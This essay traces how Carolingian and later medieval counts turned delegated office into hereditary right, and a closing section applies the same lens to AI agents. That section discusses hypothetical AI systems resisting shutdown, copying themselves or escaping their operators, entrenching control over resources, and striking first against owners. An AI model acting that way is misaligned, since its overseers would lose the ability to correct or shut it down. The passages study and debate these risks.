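Robert wanted to secure the succession of his son, Hugh the Great. In March 914 Hugh witnessed one of his father's charters as already having been granted Robert's honores, to hold after Robert's death. A second charter, supposedly from two months later, adds that Charles had consented, but the monks of Saint-Martin of Tours forged it. Lößlein suspects that the monks were recording a real memory of his consent, since Charles showed Robert exceptional favour that year. If so, Charles had gone further than his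 grandfather had at Quierzy, where the heir still had to wait for a grant after his father's death. Otherwise, Robert was leaving royal offices to his son on his own authority while on excellent terms with the king.

### Why trust broke down

Charles lost his throne because of a dispute over an abbey. After his first wife died in 917, he became very close to Hagano, a nobleman from a family on the middle Rhine. In January 920 nearly all the counts of Francia abandoned the king at Soissons because he refused to dismiss Hagano. Robert was apparently not among them, since Charles issued a diploma there at his request. Archbishop Heriveus of Reims reconciled the two sides seven months later. Charles then tried to make Hagano acceptable by having him act alongside established nobles.

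In 922 Charles took the abbey of Chelles from his aunt Rothild and gave it to Hagano. Hugh the Great, who had married Rothild's daughter, gathered supporters and marched on Laon, and Charles secretly left the city with Hagano. He came back with Lotharingian troops and raided estates of the church of Reims. On 30 June the rebels made Robert king. Robert died in battle at Soissons the following year, but the nobles still would not take Charles back. They chose Robert's son-in-law Radulf instead, and Heribert II of Vermandois took Charles prisoner.

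Lößlein argues that the nobles revolted because they no longer trusted the king to act predictably and respect their interests. He points to Charles's dealings with Gislebert, a Lotharingian magnate. Charles defeated him, restored some of his honores, isolated him from his friends and attacked again. They made peace again in 922, after the rebellion had begun, but Charles soon besieged one of Gislebert's castles. Lößlein thinks Charles probably broke both agreements. Odo had survived a similar crisis by keeping his agreements.

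This explains why the nobles preferred another king even after Robert's death, but the evidence is thin. No surviving chronicle covers the west between 900 and 919, and Flodoard, who describes the revolt, wrote in Reims, where Charles's enemies were dominant. Lößlein dates the first coolness between Charles and Robert to about 918, partly because royal charters then described Robert in less affectionate terms, but a scribe's wording is weak evidence. Geoffrey Koziol, a historian of the reign, argues that the two men had been at odds about kingship since 900. Lößlein replies that Robert asked for and received charters that embodied the policies he supposedly resented.

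Trust also cannot be the whole explanation, because Robert had become far harder to resist. Two of his daughters had married Radulf and Heribert II, whose families had once helped Charles keep Robert in check. In 921 Robert made his own treaty with the Vikings of the Loire and conceded Brittany and the district of Nantes to them.

The revolt of 922 resembles that of 830, which followed Louis the Pious's dismissal of Hugh and Matfrid in 828. In both cases a king had taken honores from a well-connected family to benefit a favourite's circle. Odo's election in 888 had made it possible for the rebels of 922 to crown one of themselves, whereas those of 830 had needed a Carolingian to lead them.

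### Slow drift or sudden crisis

The successions to the largest commands outside Brittany help to settle the question of timing.

| Date | Command | New holder | Relation to the last holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Neustria | Hugh the Abbot | Not his heir |
| 879 | Flanders | Baldwin II | Son |
| 886 | Neustria | Odo | Not his heir, but Robert the Strong's son |
| 886 | Auvergne and other honores | William the Pious | Son |
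| 888 | Neustria | Robert | Brother |
| 918 | Flanders | Arnulf and Adalulf | Sons |
| 918 | Aquitaine | William the Younger | Nephew |
| 921 | Burgundy | Radulf | Son |
| 923 | Neustria | Hugh the Great | Son |

Nine successions are too few to calculate a meaningful rate, and sons had followed their fathers in smaller counties long before 877. Still, the pattern fits a crisis better than gradual change. Charles the Bald passed over Robert the Strong's sons even after more than a quarter of a century of civil war and Viking raids, but after 888 every one of these commands went to a relative of the previous holder.

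Defenders of slow drift can fairly object that early deaths are common in royal families, and that these deaths mattered only because magnates were already so powerful. Odo would hardly have become king in 888 without Neustria, and Neustria was a single command because Charles the Bald had needed to appease Robert the Strong. The evidence therefore supports a sequence in which rivalry between kings created the great commands, Viking raids made them more useful, and the deaths of 877 to 888 removed the only family that could reassign them without seeming to favour itself. Once Odo was king, any attempt to replace a marquis was one magnate's move against another, as William the Pious evidently thought when he killed his replacement.

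Royal poverty fits this timetable less well. By 922 Charles the Simple could offer the bishop of Girona only "what little is left" to the royal power there, but he had gained all the royal estates of Lotharingia in 911 and still lost his throne in 922. The magnates also still wanted a king. When Radulf died in 936 without a surviving son, Hugh the Great, whose father and uncle had both been king, did not take the crown. He brought Charles the Simple's son Louis back from exile in England, and Louis began his reign indebted to a man whose honores he was in no position to take away.

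## Did hereditary office break kingdoms up? West Francia, Germany, Italy and England

In the summer of 936, Hugh the Great brought Louis IV home to rule the western Franks, and the eastern magnates enthroned Otto I at Aachen. In both kingdoms counts governed under a few dukes or marquises, and the leading families expected sons to succeed their fathers. Italy also had counts, whom Charlemagne had introduced after conquering the Lombards. England had never belonged to the Carolingians, but its kings also governed through great noblemen who each ran one or more shires. By 1200 the four kingdoms had very little in common, which is hard to explain if hereditary office alone determined what happened to a kingdom.

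A kingdom can break up in two ways. Its land can come under several kings, as the Carolingian empire's did in 888, or it can keep one king whose orders have no effect in most of it.

### One king and many princes in West Francia

In 898, according to *West Francia: the kingdom* (2000), the western kingdom could still have split into smaller units or gone back into a larger empire. By 1031 people from the northern tip of Flanders to the Pyrenees recognised one king, Robert II, the son of Hugh Capet, but most of them did little else for him. Scribes dated charters by the years of his reign, but contemporaries had no word for the area where people recognised him as king.

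Robert's real power lay around Paris and Orléans, and *West Francia: the northern principalities* (2000) calls it patchy even there. Five principalities dominated the rest of the north: Flanders, Normandy, Brittany, Anjou and Blois-Chartres, whose count added Champagne in about 1021. In the south, kings had last redistributed the great offices of Aquitaine in the 870s. Odo tried to do so in the 890s and failed. Robert made a long visit in 1019 and 1020, but *Western Francia: the southern principalities* (2008) describes it as only a pilgrimage, and no king intervened south of the Loire for more than a century afterwards.

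Inheritance kept some principalities intact but broke up others. A prince who left everything to one adult son passed on a working government, but his officers also passed their posts to their sons. Hugh the Great and his father had put viscounts in charge of Angers and Tours. By about 940 both viscounts' families were using the title of count, and their descendants ruled Anjou and Blois. When Hugh Capet took the crown in 987, he could no longer use the Loire command that Charles the Bald had given his great-grandfather, Robert the Strong.

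A child's succession could be just as dangerous. When a young boy inherited Flanders in 965, King Lothar, Louis IV's son, invaded and occupied Arras and Douai. Within a generation the counts recovered most of what they had lost, but the local lords of Boulogne and Guînes became counts in their own right. In Anjou, Fulk Nerra (987–1040) built castles and kept control of the men who held them. After his son died childless in 1060, the son's two nephews fought over the county until one imprisoned the other. Many castellans used the war to make themselves independent.

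The dukes of Normandy kept better control of their counts. They gave counties to their own brothers, sons and cousins, but in the 1050s Duke William, the later conqueror of England, still drove out an uncle who held Arques and a cousin who was count of Mortain. A ruler who had inherited his own position could evidently dismiss the men below him. In the areas between the large principalities, no prince had real authority and a count might dominate a single county. Around Mâcon, in Duby's account, even the count lost power to his castellans.

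Robert II tried to deprive Count Odo II of Blois of the lands in Champagne that Odo had claimed when a relative died, but Odo kept them. In a letter to the king in the 1020s, Odo argued that his birth made him fit to inherit. He wrote that his benefice came to him from his ancestors, by hereditary right and by the king's favour, and not from the royal fisc. Unlike Dhuoda, Odo did not distinguish inherited land from granted office, and he mentioned royal favour almost as a courtesy.

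### How French kings recovered the principalities

Once principalities became hereditary, kings could inherit them too. Philip II, who reigned from 1180 to 1223, acquired Artois through his first wife and much of the Vermandois after its countess died without children. Kings could also exploit the quarrels that inheritance produced.

The most important of these concerned Normandy and Anjou. Richard I of England, who held both, died in 1199 without a lawful son. His brother John and his nephew Arthur each claimed his French lands, and no settled rule decided between them. Philip accepted John in 1200 in return for 20,000 marks. Two years later, nobles from Poitou complained about John to Philip, who was John's lord for his French lands. John stayed away from the hearing, Philip's court condemned him to lose those lands, and Philip conquered Normandy in 1204. Rollo's descendants had held it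 for nearly three centuries, but kings had kept the formal right to confirm each heir throughout. Philip used that right first to charge John heavily and then to build a legal case against him.

Philip governed Normandy through baillis instead of appointing a new duke. He had described these officers in the instructions he left when he went on crusade in 1190. Each bailli held a monthly court in his district and reported to Paris three times a year. The king's older local agents, the provosts, paid a fixed sum for the right to collect his revenues, and some had turned their posts into family property. A bailli drew a salary, usually came from elsewhere and moved on after a few years. In 1254 Louis IX forbade baillis to buy land in their districts or marry their children into local families, and ordered them to stay for some weeks after leaving office to answer complaints.

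These were the remedies Weber thought rulers would try, with a salary added. An official who lived on wages had no village to pass off as his own property. Charlemagne would have found it hard to pay his counts in coin, since most of his income came as grain, livestock and labour on scattered estates. Philip could pay salaries because trade and towns had grown, and he received tolls, fines and rents in money.

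Paying officers salaries did not end hereditary office for good. Later French kings sold offices, and from 1604 an officer who paid a yearly tax could leave his post to an heir. Many of Louis XIV's judges and tax officers had therefore bought or inherited their places, yet he did not lose control of the kingdom to them. A hereditary judge could be a nuisance to the king, but the judge had no castle or army and shared his district with other royal officers who did not depend on him.

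### Dukes in Germany

Otto I and his successors often refused to let a duke's heir succeed, and they dismissed dukes who rebelled.

| Year | Duchy | Who lost it or died | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 938 | Bavaria | Eberhard, whom Otto I banished | Eberhard's uncle Berthold |
| 947 | Bavaria | Berthold, who died leaving a young son | Otto's brother Henry, husband of Eberhard's sister Judith |
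| 953 | Lotharingia | Conrad the Red, Otto's rebellious son-in-law | Otto's brother Bruno, archbishop of Cologne |
| 954 | Swabia | Liudolf, Otto's rebellious son | Burchard, probably the son of an earlier duke |
| 976 | Bavaria | Henry the Quarrelsome, son of Henry and Judith | Otto II's nephew Otto |
| 985 | Bavaria | Berthold's son, now grown up | Henry the Quarrelsome again |

No western king of the period could have done this. Yet all the new dukes were royal relatives or had a family claim to the duchy, as the historians who stress great families would expect. Otto's brother Henry was a royal relative who had also married into the old ducal house. His son inherited Bavaria, lost it after rebelling, and recovered it nine years later. Henry's grandson succeeded to the duchy in 995 and became king in 1002. Berthold's son, whom Otto had passed over as a child, also held Bavaria for two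 years. Families still expected to get a duchy back even when the king had blocked a particular heir.

Lotharingia is a good test of the idea that kings confirmed heirs where an angry family could defect to a neighbour. Its duke Gislebert went over to Louis IV in 939 and drowned in the Rhine while fleeing Otto's men. Lotharingian nobles could therefore turn to Louis, and Otto responded by sending in his own relatives. But Otto was richer than Louis and had more soldiers, so he ran less risk of losing the duchy than a weaker king would have.

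### Bishops without lawful heirs

German kings also granted counties, tolls and courts to bishops. A bishop could not lawfully marry, so he had no lawful son to claim the post, and the king could choose again each time a bishop died. Many historians believed that Otto I and his successors had built a system on this, using the bishops and abbots they appointed to balance an unreliable lay nobility. Timothy Reuter (1982), in *The 'Imperial Church System' of the Ottonian and Salian Rulers*, doubted both that the church could have balanced the nobility and that anyone had planned such a system.

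As part of his case, Reuter cites a count of about fifty bishops elected between 936 and 1106 who were related to the ruling house, and another twenty who probably were. Others came from the noble families they were supposed to balance, and some bishoprics stayed in one family for a time. Burchard became bishop of Worms soon after his brother Franco died, and Eppo succeeded his brother Warmann at Constance in 1034. Reuter quotes the historian Edgar Johnson, who thought kings often gave bishoprics to great families to placate them. On that view, a bishopric was another *honor* that kings distributed among the nobility.

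Another claim was that kings trained future bishops in the royal chapel, the staff of clergy at court. Josef Fleckenstein, the leading historian of the chapel, counted all eight bishops of Würzburg between 941 and 1090 as former royal chaplains. Reuter finds good evidence for only two of them. He suspects that Fleckenstein took any known contact with the court as evidence of belonging to the chapel, which would exaggerate the chapel's importance everywhere.

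Bishops were also harder to remove than dukes. In 1020 Archbishop Heribert of Cologne refused to help Henry II besiege the castle of Hammerstein. The later writer Rupert of Deutz reported that Henry came to Cologne intending to depose Heribert, or at least to humiliate him if he could not find reasonable grounds for deposition. Reuter infers that kings could threaten to depose a bishop but could hardly do it. Their main sanction was to withdraw their favour, which a bishop then had to win back, sometimes with money.

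Bishops also had to consider their powerful neighbours. When several men competed for the throne in 1002, the bishops of Constance and Chur supported Duke Hermann of Swabia after seeing his side burn and plunder Strasbourg, whose bishop had refused to back him. *The Church* (2008) describes the church of this period as many local churches, each led by its bishop, which makes a single royal system even less likely. Bishops sometimes sought grants of counties themselves. One archbishop of Hamburg-Bremen offered Henry III and Henry IV large sums for counties, and pensions to some of the men who held them.

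Reuter's doubts about the motives and the plan are convincing, and most historians now prefer to speak of a royal policy towards the church. But the kings did benefit, because a bishop's lands stayed together when he died and no lawful son could inherit them. Henry II, who controlled the whole German church more firmly than his predecessors, could demand ever more service in return for his grants.

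The German king's control of the bishops' lands depended on his influence over their elections, which reforming popes attacked from the 1070s. In 1122 Henry V gave up the right to invest bishops with the ring and staff, the symbols of their religious office, though he could still grant them their secular rights. Cathedral clergy, who were mostly local nobles, gradually took over the choice of bishop. Many German bishops became princes who ruled their own territories, and some of these states lasted until 1803. The king lost control of these lands even though no bishop had left his office to a lawful son.

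In 1180 a German king could still bring down the greatest prince in the country, as Frederick Barbarossa did when he deprived Henry the Lion of both Saxony and Bavaria. But Frederick gave Bavaria to one noble and divided Saxony between another and the archbishop of Cologne, because he had needed the princes to condemn Henry and they expected a share of his lands. When Philip II of France took Normandy in 1204, he had enough money and officials to keep it for himself. The German crown was also less secure, because royal dynasties died out in 1024, 1125 and 1254 and each new family had to win support. The Capetians always had a son to crown from 987 until 1316.

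### Conrad II at Milan in 1037

In northern Italy, a king used inheritance rights against great lords. Archbishop Aribert of Milan was the most powerful man in Lombardy, and in the mid-1030s the lesser vassals there rose against him and other lords who took benefices away at will. Emperor Conrad II, who was also king of Italy, came south and arrested Aribert, who escaped. In May 1037, while besieging Milan, Conrad issued a law that gave the vassals most of what they wanted.

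Unlike the capitulary that Charles the Bald issued at Quierzy, this really was a law of inheritance.

| | Quierzy, 877 | Milan, 1037 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Counties left vacant during one expedition | Land that vassals held from bishops, abbots, marquises, counts and others |
| Could the holder lose it in his lifetime? | Charles promised nothing | Only for a proven offence, after judgment by his equals |
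| Could he appeal? | Charles made no provision | Greater vassals could go to the emperor, and lesser ones to their lords or the emperor's envoy |
| Who came next if he left no son? | Anyone the emperor liked | A son's son, or a brother if the land had been their father's |

Conrad gave up very little himself. The law covered benefices from royal or church estates, and it did not promise counties to the sons of counts. A bishop or marquis could no longer take land from an old follower to reward a new one, so his vassals had less reason to fear him and could thank the emperor for that.

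Conrad had already seen the value of this in Germany. His stepson, Duke Ernst of Swabia, rebelled in 1027 and asked his counts to stand by him. According to Conrad's biographer Wipo, they answered that they were free men whose freedom the king protected, and that they had promised to support Ernst against everyone except the king, who had given them to him. Wipo also reports that Conrad won over vassals by not letting anyone take a father's benefice away from his descendants. Conrad still dismissed great men when he chose, including Ernst and, in 1035, the duke of Carinthia.

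The law failed in its immediate purpose, because Milan held out and Aribert remained archbishop. Whether it helped break up the Italian kingdom is harder to judge. In Fiore's account, the old courts collapsed only after Conrad's son Henry III died in 1056, almost twenty years after the law. If the law alone had been enough to ruin the kingdom, it should have done so sooner. But it probably made the collapse worse, since secure vassals had little to lose when royal authority disappeared. Much of the power then went to cities, which had no dynasties. Matilda, who inherited the largest lay principality in northern Italy, died without surviving children in 1115, and popes and emperors quarrelled over her lands for generations.

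### Earls and sheriffs in England

The English counterpart of a great count was the ealdorman, a nobleman who led the army of one or more shires and presided over the shire court with the bishop. From the early eleventh century he was called an earl. In *Local Government in Francia and England* (1912), the historian Helen Cam asked whether such similarities came from borrowing, a common past or coincidence. She thought King Alfred of Wessex, who reigned from 871 to 899, might well have looked to the Franks for ideas. Alfred brought over the scholar Grimbald from Saint-Bertin, and his biographer Asser used Frankish terms for a lord and a castle. If Alfred did borrow, Cam thought he would have modelled his system on Charlemagne's, because the Frankish government of his own day was in disorder. The evidence is thin, since no West Saxon laws survive from the period between King Ine, who died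 in the 720s, and Alfred.

English families held on to these posts much as Frankish ones did. Æthelstan, nicknamed the Half-King, governed East Anglia until 956, and two of his sons held it after him. Harold succeeded his father Godwine in Wessex in 1053. Mercia passed from Leofric to his son in 1057 and then to his grandson.

But in each shire the English king also had a sheriff, or shire reeve, who collected his revenues, looked after his estates and answered to him. The Carolingian missi had come only from time to time. A law of King Edgar, who died in 975, required the shire court to meet twice a year. Eleventh-century kings sent their orders in writs, short sealed letters addressed to the bishop, the earl, the sheriff and the leading landowners. Someone read the writ out in the court, so an earl who ignored the order did so in front of men who had heard it. English kings also collected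 a land tax through the shires and controlled the coinage, whereas in France many princes had taken over the coinage by then.

In 1051 Edward the Confessor quarrelled with Earl Godwine of Wessex, who gathered an army. The other earls brought their men to the king, Godwine's support fell away, and Edward exiled the family and shared out their offices. Godwine returned the next year with a fleet and regained what he had lost. Edward was no better at getting rid of a great family than Louis the Pious had been after 828, but Godwine used his strength to regain his place under the king and did not try to govern Wessex without one.

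When Earl Siward of Northumbria died in 1055, King Edward passed over Siward's young son and gave the earldom to Godwine's son Tostig, who had no roots in the north. Ten years later the northerners threw Tostig out. They chose Morcar, from the family of the Mercian earls, and marched south to make Edward appoint him. Northumbria was the region furthest from the court and most likely to break away, but even its rebels wanted the king to confirm their earl.

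After 1066 the Norman kings appointed fewer earls and relied more on sheriffs. Some sheriffs then began to pass their posts on to their heirs. Henry II held an inquiry into the sheriffs' conduct in 1170 and replaced most of them, but the Beauchamps remained hereditary sheriffs of Worcestershire. A king could tolerate a few such families when he could remove most of his sheriffs.

The sheriffs may not be the only reason English kings kept control. England was much smaller than West Francia, and its kings could reach most of the south and midlands within days. A king who could easily visit would have kept more control whatever officers he used. The royal lands around Paris were even smaller, yet the early Capetians had trouble with castellans a day's ride from the city.

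### Blaydes and Chaney on the length of reigns

All this evidence comes from individual kingdoms, whose histories differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) tried to avoid this problem by comparing how long rulers reigned in western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500, as a measure of political stability. Reigns were about equally long in both regions in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to reign longer than sultans.

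Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on landholders, who had their own resources and could bargain. Sultans relied on imported slave soldiers, such as the Mamluks of Egypt, so local notables had little to bargain with. They argue that the constraints landholders placed on European kings made the kings more secure. If this is right, the men who took over the king's land and offices helped the monarchy.

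The *Online Appendix for "The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise"* sets out the reasoning in a small model. Soldiers control a share of the land whatever the ruler does, and he keeps the rest. If they revolt, they get all the land if they win and nothing if they lose. A revolt with a 30 per cent chance of success is therefore worth, on average, 30 per cent of the land, so soldiers who hold 20 per cent expect to gain by revolting, while those who hold 40 per cent do better to stay loyal.

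The ruler in the model would never choose to give his soldiers enough land to keep them loyal. If they hold 40 per cent, he keeps 60 per cent for certain. If they hold only 20 per cent, they revolt, but he has a 70 per cent chance of keeping everything, so he does better on average. The same result holds for any figures, since soldiers stay loyal only if their share is at least as large as their chance of winning. Blaydes and Chaney also conclude that a ruler who thinks only of the present would never move to a feudal arrangement voluntarily. Their model takes the soldiers' share of the land as given, so it cannot explain how counts came to hold their counties.

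The appendix also compares how likely western European and Islamic rulers were to be deposed, by conquest or overthrow, using data on 1,574 rulers. Each figure below is the western European rate minus the Islamic rate, in percentage points.

| Century | Difference in risk of deposition |
|---|---|
| Eighth | +14 |
| Ninth | +10 |
| Tenth | −27 |
| Eleventh | −14 |
| Twelfth | −21 |
| Thirteenth | −18 |
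| Fourteenth | −21 |
| Fifteenth | −35 |

European rulers were in more danger than Muslim ones before 900 and in less danger afterwards. The eleventh-century difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but European rulers were also safer in the later centuries. The change came in the tenth century, even though western nobles overthrew Charles the Simple in that century and Hugh the Great held Louis IV prisoner for a year, so the average for western Europe clearly hides large regional differences.

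Medievalists object to the history Blaydes and Chaney use to explain their figures. The two trace feudal armies to Charlemagne's demand for troops in place of taxes, and to the stirrup, which they say made heavy cavalry decisive. As Koyama points out in his Broadstreet post, Roman taxation was declining and rulers were using levies long before Charlemagne, and the massed cavalry charge dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The change in warfare therefore came after the change in reigns it is supposed to explain.

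They also object to "feudalism" as a variable. Brown complained about its many definitions, which left nobody able to say whether feudalism came to England in 1066 or was already there. Susan Reynolds complained that it had taught historians to expect all medieval societies to be alike, "so that we need not bother to look at them". Koyama thinks these critics were arguing against opponents who no longer exist, since social scientists do not rank countries by how perfectly feudal they were. That answers Brown better than it answers Reynolds, because a comparison between western Europe and the Islamic world still treats western Europe as one thing and cannot distinguish Philip II's France from Frederick Barbarossa's Germany.

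A more serious limitation of the data for the question of break-up is that the appendix counts dukes of Bavaria and Austria as rulers alongside kings, and the county of Burgundy and the lands of the archbishop of Cologne as states. A kingdom that fell apart into duchies whose dukes died peacefully in old age would score as more stable. Long reigns are also a poor measure of how much a king governed. Robert II reigned for thirty-five years but could hardly act outside the country around Paris and Orléans.

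Blaydes and Chaney also tested Japan, where reigns became longer from about 1142, around the time feudal institutions arose there. The result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. The rulers are probably the emperors, since the list starts before the year 300. If so, they kept their thrones in an age when military governors, the shoguns, held most of the power.

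### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Hereditary office was not enough to break up a kingdom. In England, sons succeeded their fathers as earls, yet the eleventh-century kingdom had the most effective royal government in western Europe. Rollo's family held Normandy for nearly three centuries, but a French king then took it and kept it.

A kingdom could also break up without hereditary office. German bishops had no lawful heirs, yet their lands became some of the most durable independent territories in the country. The Italian cities had no hereditary rulers when they took over the powers of counts and bishops. In both places the king lost control because he lost his say in who governed, which could happen through election as well as inheritance.

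Inheritance did make it harder for kings to recover lost counties. If nobles gained a county under a weak king, a strong successor had to wait for its holder to die childless or the family to quarrel, or else risk a war. West Francia had a run of weak reigns between 877 and 987 and no sheriffs through whom a king could bypass the counts, so royal losses accumulated. Four kingdoms are too few to prove that a second royal officer in each district would have prevented this, but the Capetians' recovery supports the idea, because their baillis were agents in the provinces who owed nothing to the local families.

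## Could AI agents turn delegated authority into entrenched rights?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps on someone's behalf, using tools, accounts or money. A company that gives an agent a budget to buy supplies has delegated authority, much as Charlemagne did when he put a count in charge of a district. Like Charlemagne, the company expects to be able to take that authority back.

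Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI agents and Carolingian counts, though several writers use medieval history to think about AI. *AI Feudalism* (2026) applies the term "feudalism" to societies of AI agents such as Moltbook, a social network where almost every user is an AI. *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* is about political power in the hands of large property-holders. The nearest match is the Orange Pill Wiki entry *Feudalism as Improvised Institution*, which describes feudalism as improvisations that hardened into a lasting order and predicts something similar with AI. An online essay, *al-Mamluk Takeover*, calls the training of Mamluk slave soldiers "a masterpiece of alignment engineering". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

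### Six conditions and their AI counterparts

The history of the counties suggests six conditions that made delegated authority hard to take back.

| Condition | Carolingian example |
|---|---|
| The grantor depends on the agent | Charlemagne had no staff who could govern a district without its count |
| The agent holds resources itself | Counts lived on land and passed some royal estates off as their own |
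| Inspection thins | The missi lapsed in the west, and after 853 some counts probably inspected their own counties |
| Rival grantors bid for the agent | Discontented magnates invited Louis the German to invade in 858 |
| A successor stands ready | A count's son already had the family's land and followers |
| Others come to see the holding as rightful | Odo II of Blois claimed his benefice by hereditary right in the 1020s |

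English earls met several of these conditions in the eleventh century, but their kings kept control with the help of sheriffs. The conditions therefore made entrenchment more likely but did not guarantee it.

Suppose a hospital hands its purchasing to an AI agent. At first its human buyers check every order. After five years the buyers have left and nobody on the staff knows which suppliers deliver on time, so the hospital depends on the agent. Unlike the Carolingian kings, who never had a real alternative to their counts, the hospital could have kept a few buyers or a second agent in reserve. Even if it can no longer do without a purchasing agent, it can replace this one with another company's, as long as the new agent can read the records.

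The agent's hold on resources depends on whose account it spends from. A budget the hospital can cancel resembles a benefice, and money the agent owned outright would resemble an allod. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that any agent with goals needs resources, if only the computing power to run, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over it. That leverage would be much weaker over an agent with its own money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the danger of "substrate capture", in which a few agents gain so much influence over a shared system, such as a market, that their advantage becomes self-reinforcing. In an experiment it cites, more capable agents got better results when they negotiated with other agents. Such agents could spend their gains on more computing power, become more capable still, and do even better in the next negotiation.

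Inspection could thin because checking takes effort and the agent is usually right. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a formula for technological lock-in to show how this might happen. A person's payoff from delegating is

P/C + rn

where P is the rate at which the work succeeds, C is the effort it costs, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is the benefit each of them adds for the others. Beyond some level of use, P falls, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the skill to catch them.

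In an invented example, doing a job by hand succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 3 units of effort, while delegating it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 1. Leaving out the benefit from other users, the payoff (success rate divided by effort) is 0.3 by hand and 0.8 by delegation. If the success rate of delegation drops to 50 per cent, its payoff is still 0.5, so everyone keeps delegating even though the work is now much worse than when people did it themselves. The hospital could have another agent check the first, but if both are copies of one model, they may well make the same mistakes. Charles the Bald ran a similar risk when he appointed counts as missi in their own counties.

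A rival grantor might be another company that wants the agent's services, or someone who helps it escape its operator. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a reasonably capable system could get people's help through persuasion or promises, and could copy itself to other computers. Ordinary competition could have a similar effect without anyone bidding for the agent. If a neighbouring hospital lets its agent place orders without approval and gets better prices, the first hospital has a reason to stop requiring approval too.

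An AI agent always has a successor available, because a new version can take over the old one's accounts, records and permissions. A hospital manager, for example, may renew an agent's permissions at each upgrade because starting again would be a nuisance. This closely resembles a king confirming a count's son in his father's office. The manager could refuse at any upgrade, but after enough renewals nobody expects a refusal.

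People could come to see the agent's position as rightful because the law protects it, or because they trust it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents with a good reputation attract more business and so gain more reputation, whatever their quality. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that if engineers had built the values of the 1960s into persuasive systems that society came to rely on, that decade's moral blind spots might have become very hard to correct, partly because people would have learned their opinions from the systems.

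### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. The economy, culture and the state have served human interests partly because people could vote or choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not work without them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to take some account of what those people want. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

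Competition drives the process in their account. A firm or government that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind those that delegate, and decisions soon come too fast for people to review. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others. For example, wealth that no longer depends on workers can buy political influence, which can lead to laws that favour more automation.

In this account, the counts correspond to ordinary citizens rather than to AI agents. Carolingian kings had to bargain with counts because they couldn't govern without them, and citizens now have some of that leverage. AI officials would take it away. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI officials under a ruler's control would not build independent power bases as human officials do, so the danger is that a ruler with such obedient officials would need nobody else's consent. They still take the risk of AI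 officials gaining independent power seriously enough to propose limits on AI ownership of assets.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave two historical parallels in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. English aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Both examples suggest that formal ownership alone would not protect people. Philip II of France is a partial counterexample, because he used a formal right over Normandy to take it back after nearly three centuries. But he also had money, soldiers and officials, and an institution that had handed all its work to AI agents might have nothing comparable.

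*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, institutions would have time to adapt. The argument from competition doesn't depend on endless progress, though, because even agents of modest ability would tempt a firm to dismiss the people who check them. The pace of change matters more to the claim that people could never recover. Gradual change can also go unnoticed. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes AI as already changing government gradually, largely without the public's notice or consent.

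### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems some of the rights that Charlemagne tried to keep from his counts. Their argument concerns future systems that match human abilities and pursue long-term goals. Under present law, such a system would be its maker's property. If its goals overlapped with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. The system would have reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is off. Each side would then do best to disable the other first.

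Threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI system that already expects its owner to turn it off. A simple right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because people could withdraw it whenever they liked. Salib and Goldstein propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A system could then sell a medical discovery for computing power, and both sides would lose something if trade stopped.

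Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a small game. Each round of honest trade earns each side 4, and a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 10 and ends the game. Three rounds of trade earn each side 12, which is more than an attack earns, but two rounds earn only 8. Even with three rounds, peace isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does best to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, to show that they intend to cooperate.

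The example also assumes that an attacker ends up with 10 in total, however much it has already earned. If it could keep the 8 from two rounds of trade and then attack, it would finish with 18, and peace would fail in the last round. In a relationship with no fixed end, future trade would give an agent more reason to keep the peace, but property it could keep after breaking with its partner would still give it a reason to attack. Hildebert's family near Limoges kept the villa that Charles the Bald had lent them long after Charles had lost the power to take it back.

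Salib and Goldstein also expect conflict to be wasteful. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than that. They argue that trade could stay worthwhile even with a system better than people at everything. If it were short of computer chips, it might pay people to look after its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would gain by taking the energy.

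They concede that rights would increase the danger if an agent used its property to become so powerful that it neither feared nor needed people. To prevent this, they would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and would bar them from buying weapons or political influence. They would base penalties on how much an offence helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Charlemagne also attached duties to his grants and threatened to revoke them, and the effect of such duties depends on how well a court enforces them.

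The strongest objection Salib and Goldstein consider is that AI rights might create a "point of no return". Once AI systems owned property and had contracts with millions of people, it would be hard to agree to remove those rights. They reply that people would unite against AI rights if a system did something terrifying, and that people would have fewer moral qualms about overriding rights granted for human safety than about overriding human rights. The dismissals of 828 partly support them, because public anger helped Louis the Pious remove two great counts, Hugh and Matfrid, at one assembly. But the two men then helped to start a revolt, and most counties became hereditary through quiet successions that gave nobody a reason to unite. The reply therefore works better for a sudden disaster than for rights that become entrenched because renewing them is convenient each time.

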